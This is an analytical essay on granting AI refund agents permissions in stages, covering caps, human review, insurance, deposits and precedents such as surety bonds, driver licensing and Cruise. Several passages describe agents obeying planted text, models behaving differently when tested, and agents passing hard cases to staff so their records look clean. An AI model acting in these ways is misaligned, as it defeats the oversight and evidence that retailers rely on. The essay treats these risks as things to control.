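Direct access to data would help too. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers to monitor customers' controls, and Cowbell says it has connectors for businesses using Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The retailer would have to let an outside company see how it uses its agent, perhaps in return for a lower premium. The retailer might prefer an insurer that asked fewer questions, so a strict insurer could lose customers unless its competitors adopted the same standard.

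Insurers can also influence only the businesses that want their cover. CSIS argues that many companies treat an uninsurable activity as prohibited. If so, excluding agents from policies would slow adoption. But businesses already use agents under contracts that leave them with most of the loss. If they kept using agents without insurance, exclusions would end insurers' influence over safety.

Even an insurer with good data and willing customers would concentrate on the losses it has to pay for. CSIS raises this concern about leaving safety standards to private companies. Suppose the refund agent rejects a genuine $50 claim. The customer loses $50 but probably won't sue, and the retailer's insurer pays nothing. The insurer would have good reason to demand fewer overpayments, and the retailer could meet that demand by making the agent reject more claims.

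## Setting stages, caps, review and coverage together

Most settings in a scheme of graduated trust have side effects, as an insurer's demand for fewer overpayments does, so a retailer can't sensibly choose them one at a time. The table gives invented starting values for the refund agent.

| Parameter | Setting for the refund agent | If too loose | If too tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of trust | One configured agent on one size of refund | Good results on small refunds hide errors on large ones | Each record grows too slowly to earn a promotion |
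| Evidence required | 299 clean refunds for a $100 cap, 1,000 for $300 | Lucky agents qualify | Reliable agents wait for months |
| Promotion rule | Sample size fixed in advance, and a manager signs | A bad agent passes after enough attempts | One slip blocks a good agent |
| Demotion rule | Two wrong refunds in one day's audit | A faulty agent keeps paying | Chance errors cause frequent demotions |
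| Caps | An amount per refund and a daily total | One fault costs more than the retailer can absorb | Staff handle routine refunds and start raising the cap by habit |
| Review share | Every refund above the cap, 5% of those below | Errors go unseen | Staff approve without reading |
| Covered events | Wrong amount, wrong recipient, missing approval | Disputes and staged claims multiply | Common mistakes fall outside the cover |
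| Coverage limit | The daily total | The retailer pays for cover it can't use | The retailer bears most of a bad day |
| Deductible | $500 per incident | The retailer checks less carefully | The cover almost never pays |
| Premium | Expected loss plus a loading | The underwriter runs out of money | Only the riskiest customers buy |
| Reserve | Two claims at the full limit | Later claimants find the fund empty | Small providers can't afford to post it |
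| Claim deadline | 30 days | Evidence disappears and the reserve stays tied up | Errors surface after the deadline |
| Verifier | An outside party with access to bank records | The side that pays the verifier wins too often | Checking a $50 claim costs more than $50 |
| Appeal | A decision within five working days | Providers contest every demotion | Providers pay for the retailer's own mistakes |

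The retailer can start with the largest loss it could afford on a bad day. That figure determines the daily total, which determines the coverage limit. The agent's record then determines how large a refund it may pay unchecked, and staff review any larger ones. The premium is set last because it depends on everything else.

No combination will be best on every measure. Hua and colleagues simulated the Agentic Risk Standard with 20 versions of the curve that sets a provider's collateral. One version had the highest share of users buying cover (30%). Other versions produced the largest fall in users' losses (44%), the largest fall in failures (about 31%) and the highest final balance for the underwriter ($11,166). Chance probably influenced which version did best on each measure, but the four goals clearly conflict.

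### How much evidence a cap needs

The promotion schemes described earlier don't tie the size of a payment to the length of the agent's record. A simple rule can do so, but it is illustrative arithmetic, not a published or tested method.

Checking a refund costs c. If the agent gets a share p of refunds wrong, checking a refund of amount a saves p × a on average. The retailer should skip the check when p × a is less than c, so the largest refund it should leave unchecked is

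cap = c ÷ p

The retailer doesn't know p, but after n clean refunds it can use the 95% upper bound of about 3/n. The cap is then c × n ÷ 3. At $1 a check, the cap rises by $1 for every three clean refunds, so 1,000 clean refunds support a cap of about $333, and 30,000 support about $10,000.

Under this rule, the retailer can expect to lose no more on an unchecked refund than it saves by not checking it, provided p is below the bound. The bound is deliberately cautious. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after 1,000 clean refunds is about one in 1,000, which would allow a cap of about $1,000.

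The rule also assumes that errors are equally likely at every amount, that a check catches every error, that the full value of a wrong refund is lost, and that nobody is attacking the agent.

The most important assumption is that large refunds fail at the same rate as small ones. If they do, the 30,000 refunds the agent has handled after 30 clean weeks justify a $10,000 cap. But only 150 of those refunds were close to $2,000. If large refunds have their own failure rate, 150 clean ones support a cap of about $50. The agent would need 6,000 clean large refunds to justify leaving a $2,000 payment unchecked, which would take 23 years.

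Imperfect review raises the cap. If staff catch half of all errors, each check saves half as much, so 1,000 clean refunds support a cap of $667 instead of $333. The cap rises because the retailer gets less for each dollar it spends on checks, not because the agent is safer, and the retailer would do better to improve the checks.

The $333 cap can rise or fall depending on how much the retailer loses on each error. If a typical error pays $80 when $40 was due, the retailer loses only half the refund, and the cap doubles to $667. If the retailer loses the whole refund and each error costs another $100 to investigate and correct, the cap falls to $233.

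An attacker who learns the cap will submit claims just below it. Suppose one in 100 refunds of that size is a successful fraud. The failure rate is then at least 1%, so the cap should fall to $100, and the attacker can then claim $99. The rule therefore can't protect the retailer from someone who adapts to it, and the retailer still needs a limit on total daily refunds, limits per customer and random audits.

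### A four-stage plan for refunds

Suppose 900 of the weekly refunds are for $100 or less and total $21,000. Another 95 are between $100 and $300 and total $19,000, and the five large ones total $10,000. A single limit applies to the total of all unchecked payments in any 24-hour period. If staff always stop a faulty agent within a day, that limit is also the most that can be lost through unchecked refunds.

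| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to enter | Weekly review cost | Exposure from unchecked refunds | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Draft | Propose refunds, which staff pay | None | $1,000 | $0 | None |
| 2. Approval | Send payments, which the harness holds until an employee approves | 59 clean drafts, spread over a week | $1,075 | $0 | The provider pays if a payment leaves without approval |
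| 3. Small refunds | Pay up to $100 unchecked | 299 clean refunds of that size, spread over four weeks | $145 | $4,000 | Up to $4,000 per incident, after a $500 deductible |
| 4. Medium refunds | Pay up to $300 unchecked | 1,000 clean refunds between $100 and $300 | $55 | $7,500 | Up to $7,500 per incident, after a $500 deductible |

At stage 2, a second employee rechecks the 299 sampled refunds, because the exposure is $0 only if the approvals are correct. The recheck costs about $75 a week more. Spreading the sample over four weeks also improves the chance of catching a fault that lasts a day or two.

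The evidence for stage 4 comes from refunds between $100 and $300, all of which staff approve at stages 2 and 3. At 95 a week, reaching 1,000 refunds takes about 11 weeks, including the four weeks at stage 2. An agent that never fails could therefore reach stage 4 about 12 weeks after it starts.

Most of the benefit comes before stage 4. Moving from stage 2 to stage 3 saves more than $850 a week in reviews, while a 1% failure rate on the small refunds would cost $210. Stage 4 saves only another $90 a week and could cost $57 in errors, using the 0.3% bound. A cautious retailer might reasonably stop at stage 3.

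Good agents will also often fail the stage 4 test. An agent that gets one refund in 1,000 wrong would lose the retailer about 20 cents on an average $200 refund, well below the $1 cost of a check. Yet it has only a 37% chance of getting 1,000 refunds in a row right. The retailer could instead plan from the start to test about 1,580 refunds and allow one error. This raises the agent's chance of passing to 53% but extends the test from about 11 weeks to 17.

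The plan has no stage for $2,000 refunds because the evidence would take decades to collect and five checks a week cost $5. Tomašev and colleagues similarly point out that, in delegation generally, rigorous monitoring can cost enough to make a person the cheaper choice for high-consequence tasks.

#### Moving the agent back

The demotion rule in the table sends the agent back one stage when a day's audit finds two wrong refunds. At stage 4, staff audit about seven refunds a day. If the auditors catch every error, an agent with a 1% failure rate would trigger a demotion by chance about once in 16 months. A fault that made one refund in ten wrong would trigger one after about a week and about $3,800 in wrong payments. A fault that made every refund wrong would trigger one the same day.

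Demotion must also apply to payments already in the queue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a trading order that a system approves under version 41 of an agent's permissions. Before the order goes out, the system reduces the agent's trading limit in response to new evidence, creating version 42. A check at execution should reject the old approval and require a new one. Without this check, a refund agent demoted at noon could still pay every refund it had queued that morning.

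AWS pairs a safety demotion with a rollback to the last known stable version. Rollback also helps the retailer because the existing evidence comes from the older version.

### Cover before promotion, or afterwards

The retailer can refuse to promote the agent until somebody agrees to cover the extra loss, or it can promote the agent first and buy cover once the agent has a record at the new stage.

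Requiring cover first leaves no uncovered period, and it gives the retailer a second opinion from a party that will lose money if the opinion is wrong. But an underwriter with few past claims may quote a high price for a safe agent or refuse to quote. Waiting to price the cover gives the underwriter direct evidence about the new stage, but the retailer bears any losses in full while the agent is least experienced. The retailer may also have moved its reviewers to other work by then, which would weaken its position if the quote was high.

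Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a fault that uses up the whole daily total. Above the $500 deductible, the expected yearly loss at stage 4 is $350, and a 50% loading would make the premium $525. If the underwriter took 11 weeks to produce a quote, waiting at stage 3 would cost the retailer $990 in extra reviews. Moving to stage 4 without cover for those weeks would add an expected loss of about $74 above the deductible. The retailer should move to stage 4 without waiting if it can afford to lose $7,500.

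A retailer without the daily cap might lose $286,000 in a day, enough to close a small business. That retailer should get cover first, because the small expected loss would be a poor guide to its risk. The two rules can therefore apply at different stages of one plan, with cover required wherever the possible loss exceeds what the retailer could pay itself.

A policy for $7,500 would probably cost an insurer more to administer than it brought in. The retailer would more likely get this cover from the provider's deposit or as part of a larger policy.

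Coverage should be an additional condition of promotion and shouldn't reduce the evidence required. A cheap quote can come from poor judgement, as it did in the Agentic Risk Standard's simulation. The standard lets coverage replace some human review. When a person requests a job directly and has paid the premium, either that person or the underwriter can approve releasing the money. The underwriter has a reason to be careful, but only about losses up to the coverage limit.

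A strict requirement can also look more protective than it is. In the same simulation, an underwriter that treated every job as certain to fail would demand collateral equal to the job's full value. Under its assumptions, few providers would post that collateral, and 45% of all jobs would never happen. Hua and colleagues report that when the underwriter greatly overestimated risk, failures fell by 40% to 42% and users' losses by about 53%. Those figures are close to what the cancelled work and the few covered jobs would produce together, so much of the apparent protection seems to come from jobs not being done.

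### What a deposit can deter

A provider's deposit pays for losses, and it can also discourage the provider from causing them. Suppose a vendor earns its agent a place at stage 4 with an expensive model and then secretly substitutes a cheap one. Let G be what the vendor gains, q the chance that the retailer can prove the breach, D the deposit and F the profit the vendor would lose on future business. The substitution doesn't pay if

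G < q × (D + F)

If the vendor would save $6,000 and has $3,000 in future profit at stake, the deposit needed to deter the substitution depends heavily on q. In the customer-service benchmark described earlier, the original records revealed about 18% of violations, and better records revealed about 60%. Those rates are for broken promises, not secret model changes, but they show how much evidence matters. The deposit would have to exceed about $30,500 at 18% and about $7,000 at 60%. For an honest provider, keeping better records may well be cheaper than tying up another $23,500.

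False findings weaken the deterrent because an honest vendor may lose its deposit too. The deterrent depends on how much more likely a vendor is to lose the deposit if it cheats. If the retailer wrongly found 7.4% of honest vendors in breach, the required deposit at a 60% chance of proving a real breach would rise from about $7,000 to $8,400.

The condition describes a vendor that weighs gains against losses. The language model inside the agent doesn't weigh them on its own account. It doesn't own the deposit, and forfeiting the money doesn't change the model. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* contrasts agents with trusted employees, who may avoid a permitted but unwise action because they fear for their job or reputation. Agents don't respond to career risks or penalties in that way.

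A deposit can therefore work only by changing what people do before the agent acts. The vendor can test more thoroughly, write better prompts, add checks to the harness or choose another model. If it rents the model from a large developer, it can't retrain the model's core behaviour, and the developer's contract probably limits how much of the loss the vendor can recover. The developer, which is best placed to fix a fault in that behaviour, may then have very little money at stake.

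Promotion gives a vendor an incentive to keep its agent's record clean by making the agent pass every difficult refund to staff. The agent would then reach stage 4 without having handled a hard case, so the retailer should count how often the agent hands work over and include those cases in its tests.

### Cheap new identities

The deterrence condition counts future profit as something the provider can lose, but a provider that can return under a new name loses much less. Friedman and Resnick (1999) analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* for early internet communities such as auction sites.

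In their model, strangers meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate. Two cooperators earn 1 point each. Someone who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. Two cheaters earn nothing. Everyone can see the history attached to a name, but a player can take a new name for free.

If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had just cheated, and they would have no incentive to cheat. When players can change names at will, a cheater can come back as a newcomer and be treated like everyone else. All players could respond to any cheating by refusing to cooperate, but then a single mistake or malicious player would end cooperation.

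Friedman and Resnick's solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". An established player sometimes cheats a newcomer, who cooperates anyway. Taking a new name then puts a player at a disadvantage, so established players have a reason to protect their old names. Honest newcomers bear the same disadvantage although they did nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better. If 10% of players leave and are replaced each round, the dues reduce earnings by about 5% compared with full cooperation.

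Probation has a similar effect for agents. In the four-stage plan, reviewing a new vendor's agent costs about $5,650 more over 12 weeks than reviewing an agent already at stage 4. If the vendor pays the difference, escaping a bad reputation by taking a new name costs it at least that much. If the retailer pays, the vendor can change names cheaply, and the retailer has a reason to keep its existing vendor even when a newcomer is slightly better.

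Friedman and Resnick considered replacing dues with an entry fee. A fee high enough to deter rich players keeps poor ones out, and a large deposit would likewise keep out small software companies. They preferred entry fees to forfeitable bonds on the internet because a bond needs a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. A platform that already employs a verifier has such an authority, so this objection to bonds is weaker for agents.

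They also proposed giving each person a single permanent identifier for each community. An intermediary would check that the person didn't already have one, then certify it without learning which name the person had chosen. Vendors sign contracts under their own names, so a platform could more simply keep records of each company and its owners. That wouldn't catch every new shell company, but it would make returning under a new name harder.

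### Starting small

Economic theory also supports raising the stakes gradually. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) studied two partners who are each unsure whether the other will cooperate or betray them, and who jointly set the stakes as the relationship goes on. In the most efficient outcomes, partners generally start small and raise the stakes over time. Trustworthy and untrustworthy partners separate quickly, and two trustworthy partners can work together no matter how pessimistic they were at first.

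The result applies better to a vendor deciding whether to cheat than to a model that makes mistakes. A dishonest vendor chooses between a small gain now and a larger one later, and it may reveal itself early if it loses enough by waiting. An attacker who loses nothing by waiting has no reason to strike under a $100 cap when a $300 cap is a few weeks away. A faulty model doesn't make this choice, so low stakes limit the damage from its errors but don't reveal them any sooner.

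Quick separation also depends on whether the partners can renegotiate the terms. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) found that a strong condition on renegotiation singles out one outcome in which the partners start small, and contrasted it with the quick separation in the other paper. A retailer that reopens its promotion rules whenever a vendor complains may therefore learn less from the early stages than a retailer that fixes the rules in advance.

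Friedman and Resnick are less favourable to starting with small stakes. In their model, low-stakes trading wastes part of what both sides could have earned, while dues transfer that value from newcomers to established players. But they treat reputation only as a motive for good behaviour, and explicitly not as a signal of skill. A platform starts an agent on small refunds largely because it doesn't know how skilled the agent is, and probation supplies that information. Their preference for dues would apply more directly to a vendor whose agent the platform had already tested thoroughly.

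### How coverage can weaken care

Coverage gives a retailer a reason to check less, and in a staged scheme careless checking also makes the evidence for promotion less reliable. Suppose an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and must process 299 without a reviewer catching an error to reach stage 3. If reviewers caught every error, it would have a 5% chance of passing. If they caught 80%, the chance would be 9%. If they caught only 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the chance would be 67%.

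A covered retailer could therefore promote a bad agent because its staff had stopped checking the work they approved. The promotion would raise both the agent's cap and the coverage limit, so the next failure could be larger. To prevent this, an underwriter could refuse to count any approval from reviewers who missed too many planted errors.

The Agentic Risk Standard's simulation can't show this effect, because it sets each job's chance of failure regardless of whether the job is covered. On the $100 job described earlier, the underwriter charges $9 and bears $50 of any loss. It expects a profit at the assumed 15% failure rate, but would expect a loss if cover made the parties slightly more careless and the rate rose above 18%.

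### Losses that money cannot repair

The cap formula, the coverage limit and the deductible all require a loss stated in dollars. Hua and colleagues list harms with no agreed price, including defamation, biased output, loss of privacy and psychological harm. They suggest research into measurable stand-ins that a contract could use for these harms.

A stand-in can make payment quick and predictable, but it can also give a vendor a reason to break a rule when paying costs less than complying. Suppose a vendor owes $500 for each customer record its agent leaks, and a filter that would prevent ten such leaks a year costs $10,000 a year. The vendor saves $5,000 a year by leaving the filter out and paying for the leaks.

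The customers may lose far more than $500. If the refund agent gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, no payment can make the address secret again. A clean record on refunds gives no information about this risk, since the agent may never have received such a request. The retailer should therefore withhold the power to disclose addresses from the agent at every stage of the promotion scheme.

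## Adaptation of existing systems or a new problem

Most parts of the four-stage plan have an older counterpart. eBay limits what new sellers can list, building contractors post bonds, and teenagers drive under restrictions before they get a full licence. Hua and colleagues, who designed the Agentic Risk Standard, list the protections that seven older kinds of business use, including the margin deposits that financial traders post, and say their standard applies the same principle to agents.

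Others think agents break assumptions that the older systems depend on. AWS says this about access management. Phil Dawson of the insurer Armilla says it about insurance, telling Newsmax that replacing human oversight with AI "really challenges some of the fundamental logic of existing insurance coverage". Both sides could be right, because an old institution might supply a good cap without helping to set a premium.

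### Seller limits and payment reserves

Online marketplaces are a close match for stages and caps, since they also admit strangers and adjust their access later. eBay's *Selling limits* explains that the company automatically reviews each seller's monthly limit, using sales volume and buyers' feedback. A seller who is new to a category may have a separate limit there, much as the refund agent needs a separate record for large refunds. Current listings and sold items both count towards the limit, so a seller can't exceed it by listing everything at once.

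eBay asks for little evidence. According to eBay's *Limits on how much you can sell*, new UK sellers can use tools for listing in bulk after 90 days and ten positive ratings. A seller who disappoints one buyer in four could easily collect ten positive ratings. But disappointed buyers usually complain, which gives eBay a way to catch bad sellers later. A customer who gets too large a refund has little reason to report it, so the retailer can't rely on customer feedback in the same way.

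Payment companies add a deposit that builds up over time. PayPal's *What are reserves?* gives an example in which the company holds back 10% of each day's takings for 90 days. A seller taking $1,000 a day would have $9,000 on hold after 90 days. PayPal normally takes disputed payments from the seller's available balance, but it can use the reserve if the seller goes out of business. A reserve would therefore help with a vendor that is about to close and no longer cares about its reputation.

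Marketplaces also hold money back when they see warning signs. Etsy lists a sudden jump in orders, late shipping and a rise in refunds among its reasons. Amazon's *Account Level Reserve for New Sellers* also lists unexpected changes in account activity. A retailer could likewise ask for a larger deposit if an agent's weekly refunds suddenly doubled.

The percentages would have to change, though. PayPal holds a share of the money that buyers might want back, whereas an agent's vendor receives only its fee. If the fee is $12,000 a year, holding back 10% of 90 days' fees would set aside about $300. Even holding back all of them would set aside only about $3,000, less than half the $7,500 exposure at stage 4.

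Reserves can also harm honest sellers. The Week's *Etsy under fire for withholding money from sellers* quotes a seller's partner, who said that a reserve they had no way to lift had "destroyed" the business. Etsy replied that temporary holds were common across marketplaces, and it says that in 2022 most of the money became available within two weeks of the order on average. Some sellers wait longer than that, so a small software vendor would need a way to appeal.

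#### Two marketplaces, opposite results

Many marketplaces also promise to reimburse buyers, which is a form of coverage. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2013), in *More Trusting, Less Trust?*, studied Eachnet, an early Chinese equivalent of eBay. In October 2001, Eachnet began to reimburse cheated buyers up to 3,000 yuan, enough to cover 98% of transactions in full. Eleven months later it cut the limit to 1,000 yuan and added a 100-yuan deductible, so a buyer who had paid 500 yuan could recover 400, and one who had paid 100 or less got nothing.

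Sellers behaved worse when buyer protection was more generous. They received fewer positive ratings and more official warnings, and the market shrank. Cai and colleagues suggest that protected buyers were willing to pay more, which attracted dishonest sellers in particular. The researchers couldn't separate the effect of the first policy from Eachnet's rapid growth, so their evidence comes mainly from the later cut in protection, which affected cheap and expensive goods differently.

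*Reputation and Regulations* found the opposite at eBay, where buyer protection improved sellers' quality and drove out more of the bad ones. The study estimates that the protection raised total welfare by 2.9%.

The results may differ because of who paid. Eachnet's buyers and sellers exchanged money outside the platform, so it could not withhold payments, and its warnings carried no fine. eBay normally makes the seller repay the refund. If this explains the results, coverage for agents should make the provider bear part of the cost, as collateral does. Coverage that only reassures the retailer could attract careless vendors.

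### Surety bonds

A surety bond is the clearest precedent for an underwriter who vouches for someone else's work. The surety promises a project's owner that a contractor will do the job, and takes responsibility for completing it if the contractor can't. The Congressional Research Service's *SBA Surety Bond Guarantee Program* (2025) explains that the US government requires a bond on federal construction contracts above $150,000. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *28.102-2 Amount required* sets the amount at 100% of the contract price, unless the official in charge decides less would be enough.

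The best evidence for bonds is *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement* (Giuffrida and Rovigatti, 2022), which compared federal construction contracts from 2005 to 2015 using variation in the threshold above which contractors needed a bond. Bonding reduced delays by 10.5% and extra costs by 3.7%. After subtracting the cost of the bonds, the savings were about 4% of the federal construction budget.

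Giuffrida and Rovigatti found suggestive evidence that sureties achieved this by choosing better contractors and monitoring their work. An underwriter with its own money at stake may likewise reduce AI agents' failures as well as pay for them. But it may not be able to judge a language model as well as it judges a builder, which has accounts, equipment and finished buildings to inspect.

The surety industry's own figures are more favorable to bonding but deserve less weight. EY's *The economic value of surety bonds* (2025), commissioned by a trade association, found that 96% of respondents reported checks on contractors before bonded projects, compared with 61% for unbonded ones. It also concluded that bonded projects generally cost owners less overall. But to reach that conclusion, EY assumed that unbonded projects fail 2.5, 5 or 10 times as often, and it did not adjust for riskier projects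 having more trouble getting bonds.

Small contractors have long struggled to get bonds, and small software vendors might too. The US Small Business Administration therefore guarantees 80% to 90% of the surety's loss on qualifying contracts. This helps newcomers but gives the surety less reason to be careful. In its early years, the programme guaranteed 16,118 contracts instead of the predicted 8,000 or so. Its fees didn't cover its costs, and in 1976 the agency doubled the share of the premium it charged sureties and introduced a deductible.

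Relying on a surety's judgement can also make it unclear who is responsible for a bad choice. *Playing It Safe or Playing Favorites*, an article in the American University Law Review, argues that having both sureties and government officials vet contractors adds costs and creates gaps in accountability. A retailer would have the same problem if its manager promoted an agent because the underwriter had approved it, while the underwriter assumed the manager had checked the agent's work.

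The bond would need to scale with the agent's exposure instead of the contract price. A bond equal to the refund agent's $12,000 annual fee would cover one $7,500 bad day at stage 4, but not two in full.

### Staged permission for drivers, driverless cars and bots

New drivers in the United States go through three stages, according to the road safety agency NHTSA. They first drive under supervision, then alone with limits in risky situations, and finally with full privileges. NHTSA recommends at least six months in the first stage, followed by six to 12 months with limits on passengers and on unsupervised driving after 9 or 10 p.m. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) says every state now has some version of this system, though the rules mostly apply to people under 18.

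Graduated driver licensing is the best-tested precedent for granting permissions in stages. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* compared states' laws between 1996 and 2007. Fatal crash rates among drivers aged 15 to 17 were 30% lower under laws rated good than under laws rated poor.

UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* reports that staged driver licensing was followed by 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds but 12% more among 18-year-olds, who were free of the restrictions. *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* says some experts suspect that teenagers wait until 18 to avoid the staged rules. A retailer that put its agents on probation could create a similar loophole if it let an unsupervised script make the same payments.

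Licensing also works partly because drivers improve with practice, but a refund agent doesn't usually improve during probation unless somebody changes it. The retailer learns about the agent by supervising it, so the number and variety of refunds the agent handles matter more than how long probation lasts.

California's permits for driverless cars come closer to the full scheme. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles has issued separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. Under the rules in force in 2023, a company could get a permit only if it showed that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. The state also had a way to demote companies.

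In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors, struck a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles moved the whole fleet back a stage by suspending Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment but letting it continue testing with safety drivers. One case can't show how many crashes the permits prevented. The department also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which illustrates why a platform needs records that the provider doesn't control.

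Wikipedia has used a simpler system for software that edits its articles. On the English-language site, a bot's operator describes the task to a group of experienced volunteers, who can allow a short trial and check the results before approving it. Small fixes don't generally require another approval, but a completely new task usually does. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions. Wikipedia needs no insurance because editors can use the saved history of every page to reverse a bad edit. A retailer could copy the trial and the rule on new tasks, but it can't reverse a payment as easily.

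### What agents change

The precedents were built for people, companies or ordinary software. An agent resembles each of them in some ways, so the useful comparison matches particular features of agents with the remedies that older systems used for those features.

#### Updates that change behaviour

AWS's objection that access management assumes consistent behaviour is true of the simplest systems. But *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* cites several earlier methods that change permissions as conditions change, including "zero trust" security, which rechecks access continually instead of trusting anyone already inside a network.

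The harder problem is knowing what to recheck when the language model changes. Programmers can read the changes to a Wikipedia bot's code, but nobody can read a new model's internal numbers and list the refunds it will decide differently. The retailer can retest the model as it would ordinary software, but it has to test much more because it can't rule out changes in other decisions.

The same paper also describes research systems that change without a new release, by rewriting their own prompts, skills and memory while they work. Testing before release can't catch these changes, so the paper proposes that an agent should not automatically keep its permissions after a significant change. Driver licensing is based on the opposite assumption, that experience makes a driver safer.

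#### Thousands of copies

Manufacturers have long recalled products that share a fault. After its crash, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software. An AI developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers faster than that, though it can't recall copies of an open model that others have downloaded.

A recall prevents further losses but doesn't pay for past ones. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Insuring emerging risks from AI* that one model's failure could affect many applications, a problem of correlated loss that insurers already face.

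Copies do have one advantage, because a retailer that finds a fault can warn all the others. Somebody has to collect the cases, though. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, in which American anaesthetists studied malpractice claims to learn how patients had been injured. The method would work well for agents if companies agreed to share their failures and somebody updated the findings as models changed.

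#### Text that redirects the agent

Office workers fall for planted instructions too. A criminal may email an accounts clerk a false invoice, or pose as the chief executive and ask for an urgent transfer. Companies guard against this by calling the supplier on a known number and requiring two people to approve large payments.

Both remedies can work for agents if the second approver is a person, or a script that checks the order without reading the customer's message. A trick that fools one clerk may not fool another, but two copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistake.

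Insurance for employee fraud is harder to adapt to AI agents. It typically pays when a worker steals, but an agent that obeys planted text takes nothing for itself. Dawson described a commercial real estate company that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee but had to use a special policy. Armilla sells cover for AI, so Dawson has an interest in this argument, but the refund agent's poor fit with existing policies supports him. Even so, the insurer had to redefine which losses the special policy covered but could keep the rest of the insurance arrangement.

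#### Different behaviour under test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are an older example of products with software that detected when they were being tested. In 2015, US regulators revealed that the company had programmed the cars to reduce their emissions during official tests and pollute far more in normal use. Researchers had found the difference by measuring exhaust as the cars were driven on the road. European regulators later added road tests to their approval process.

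Language models can often tell when someone is evaluating them, so testing them in ordinary use also helps. But Volkswagen's engineers had written specific code, which investigators could find, and there was a company to punish. A model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and inspecting the model can't yet rule this out. It can also respond to subtle clues in the wording of a case. Road tests therefore suggest a useful method, but they don't show that a platform could detect the problem reliably.

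#### Nothing to lose

An agent can't pay compensation, and punishment doesn't deter it. The law already holds employers responsible for what employees do in the course of their work, which deals with cases where a worker can't pay for the damage. Weil and colleagues say courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents. An injured customer would then have a company to sue, but the company might be a shell with no money.

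Older remedies for shell companies work well for AI agents too, because they apply to the people and businesses behind the agent. Weil and colleagues propose compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. Sureties usually require contractors to reimburse them for any claim they pay, and often make the contractor's owners personally promise to do so. A platform could ask a small vendor's owners for the same promise, although some honest vendors would refuse.

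An employee's sense of when to hold back is harder to replace. A clerk who received 40 identical complaints in an hour would probably stop and ask a manager, even if every refund was within the rules. The retailer may never have written a rule for this because it could rely on the clerk's judgement. Before an agent takes over, the retailer has to notice that the rule is missing and add it as a cap on refunds.

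#### Losses that happen faster than review

Automated trading is the closest precedent for how fast AI agents could cause losses. On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its technicians had failed to install new code on one of eight servers, and the old code on that server sent out a flood of orders.

US rules already required brokers to check orders against preset limits before sending them. The Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account involved but hadn't connected it to any automatic control. The same kind of check applies directly to agents, and it has to be automatic for them too, because a daily cap on refunds won't stop an agent if it exists only in a policy document.

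A retailer can also delay payments. Etsy releases reserved funds once an order is on its way to the buyer. The retailer could similarly hold refunds for 24 hours and have staff audit a sample of each batch before it went out. Staff would almost always catch a fault that made every refund wrong before any money left. Customers would wait an extra day, and rare errors would still get through.

### Which parts carry over

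Trout and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They model parts of their proposal on institutions such as Underwriters Laboratories, which tests products for safety, but they say insurers will struggle to keep pace with AI using their usual pricing methods. The comparison of individual parts supports this mixed view.

| Part of the scheme | Closest precedent | How well it transfers |
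|---|---|---|
| Permission stages | Driver licensing and California's permits | Carries over |
| Demotion | California's suspension of Cruise | Carries over, with automatic triggers for faster agents |
| Caps | eBay's limits and trading controls | Carries over, with one total for all copies |
| Promotion evidence | eBay ratings and Wikipedia trials | Needs far more cases, from each kind of work |
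| Review | Two-person approval | Needs a second reviewer that doesn't share the agent's model |
| Deposits | PayPal reserves and surety bonds | Needs amounts based on exposure instead of fees |
| Insurance for one agent's errors | Surety bonds and employee fraud cover | Needs wording that includes honest mistakes |
| Insurance for shared failures | Product recalls, for stopping the fault | Lacks a proven way to price and pay for the losses |
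| Resets after updates | Wikipedia's approval of new tasks | Lacks a reliable way to tell what changed |
| Tests of a model that may recognise them | Road tests for car emissions | Lacks a reliable way to rule out hidden behaviour |

The gaps in the last two rows weaken the evidence for promotion, but a cap enforced by software outside the agent still works. If a new model behaved perfectly in every test and then paid out as much as it could, the retailer would lose at most $7,500 a day at stage 4. The retailer can therefore use agents for refunds before anyone solves those problems. A cap on payments does not protect against leaks of private information.
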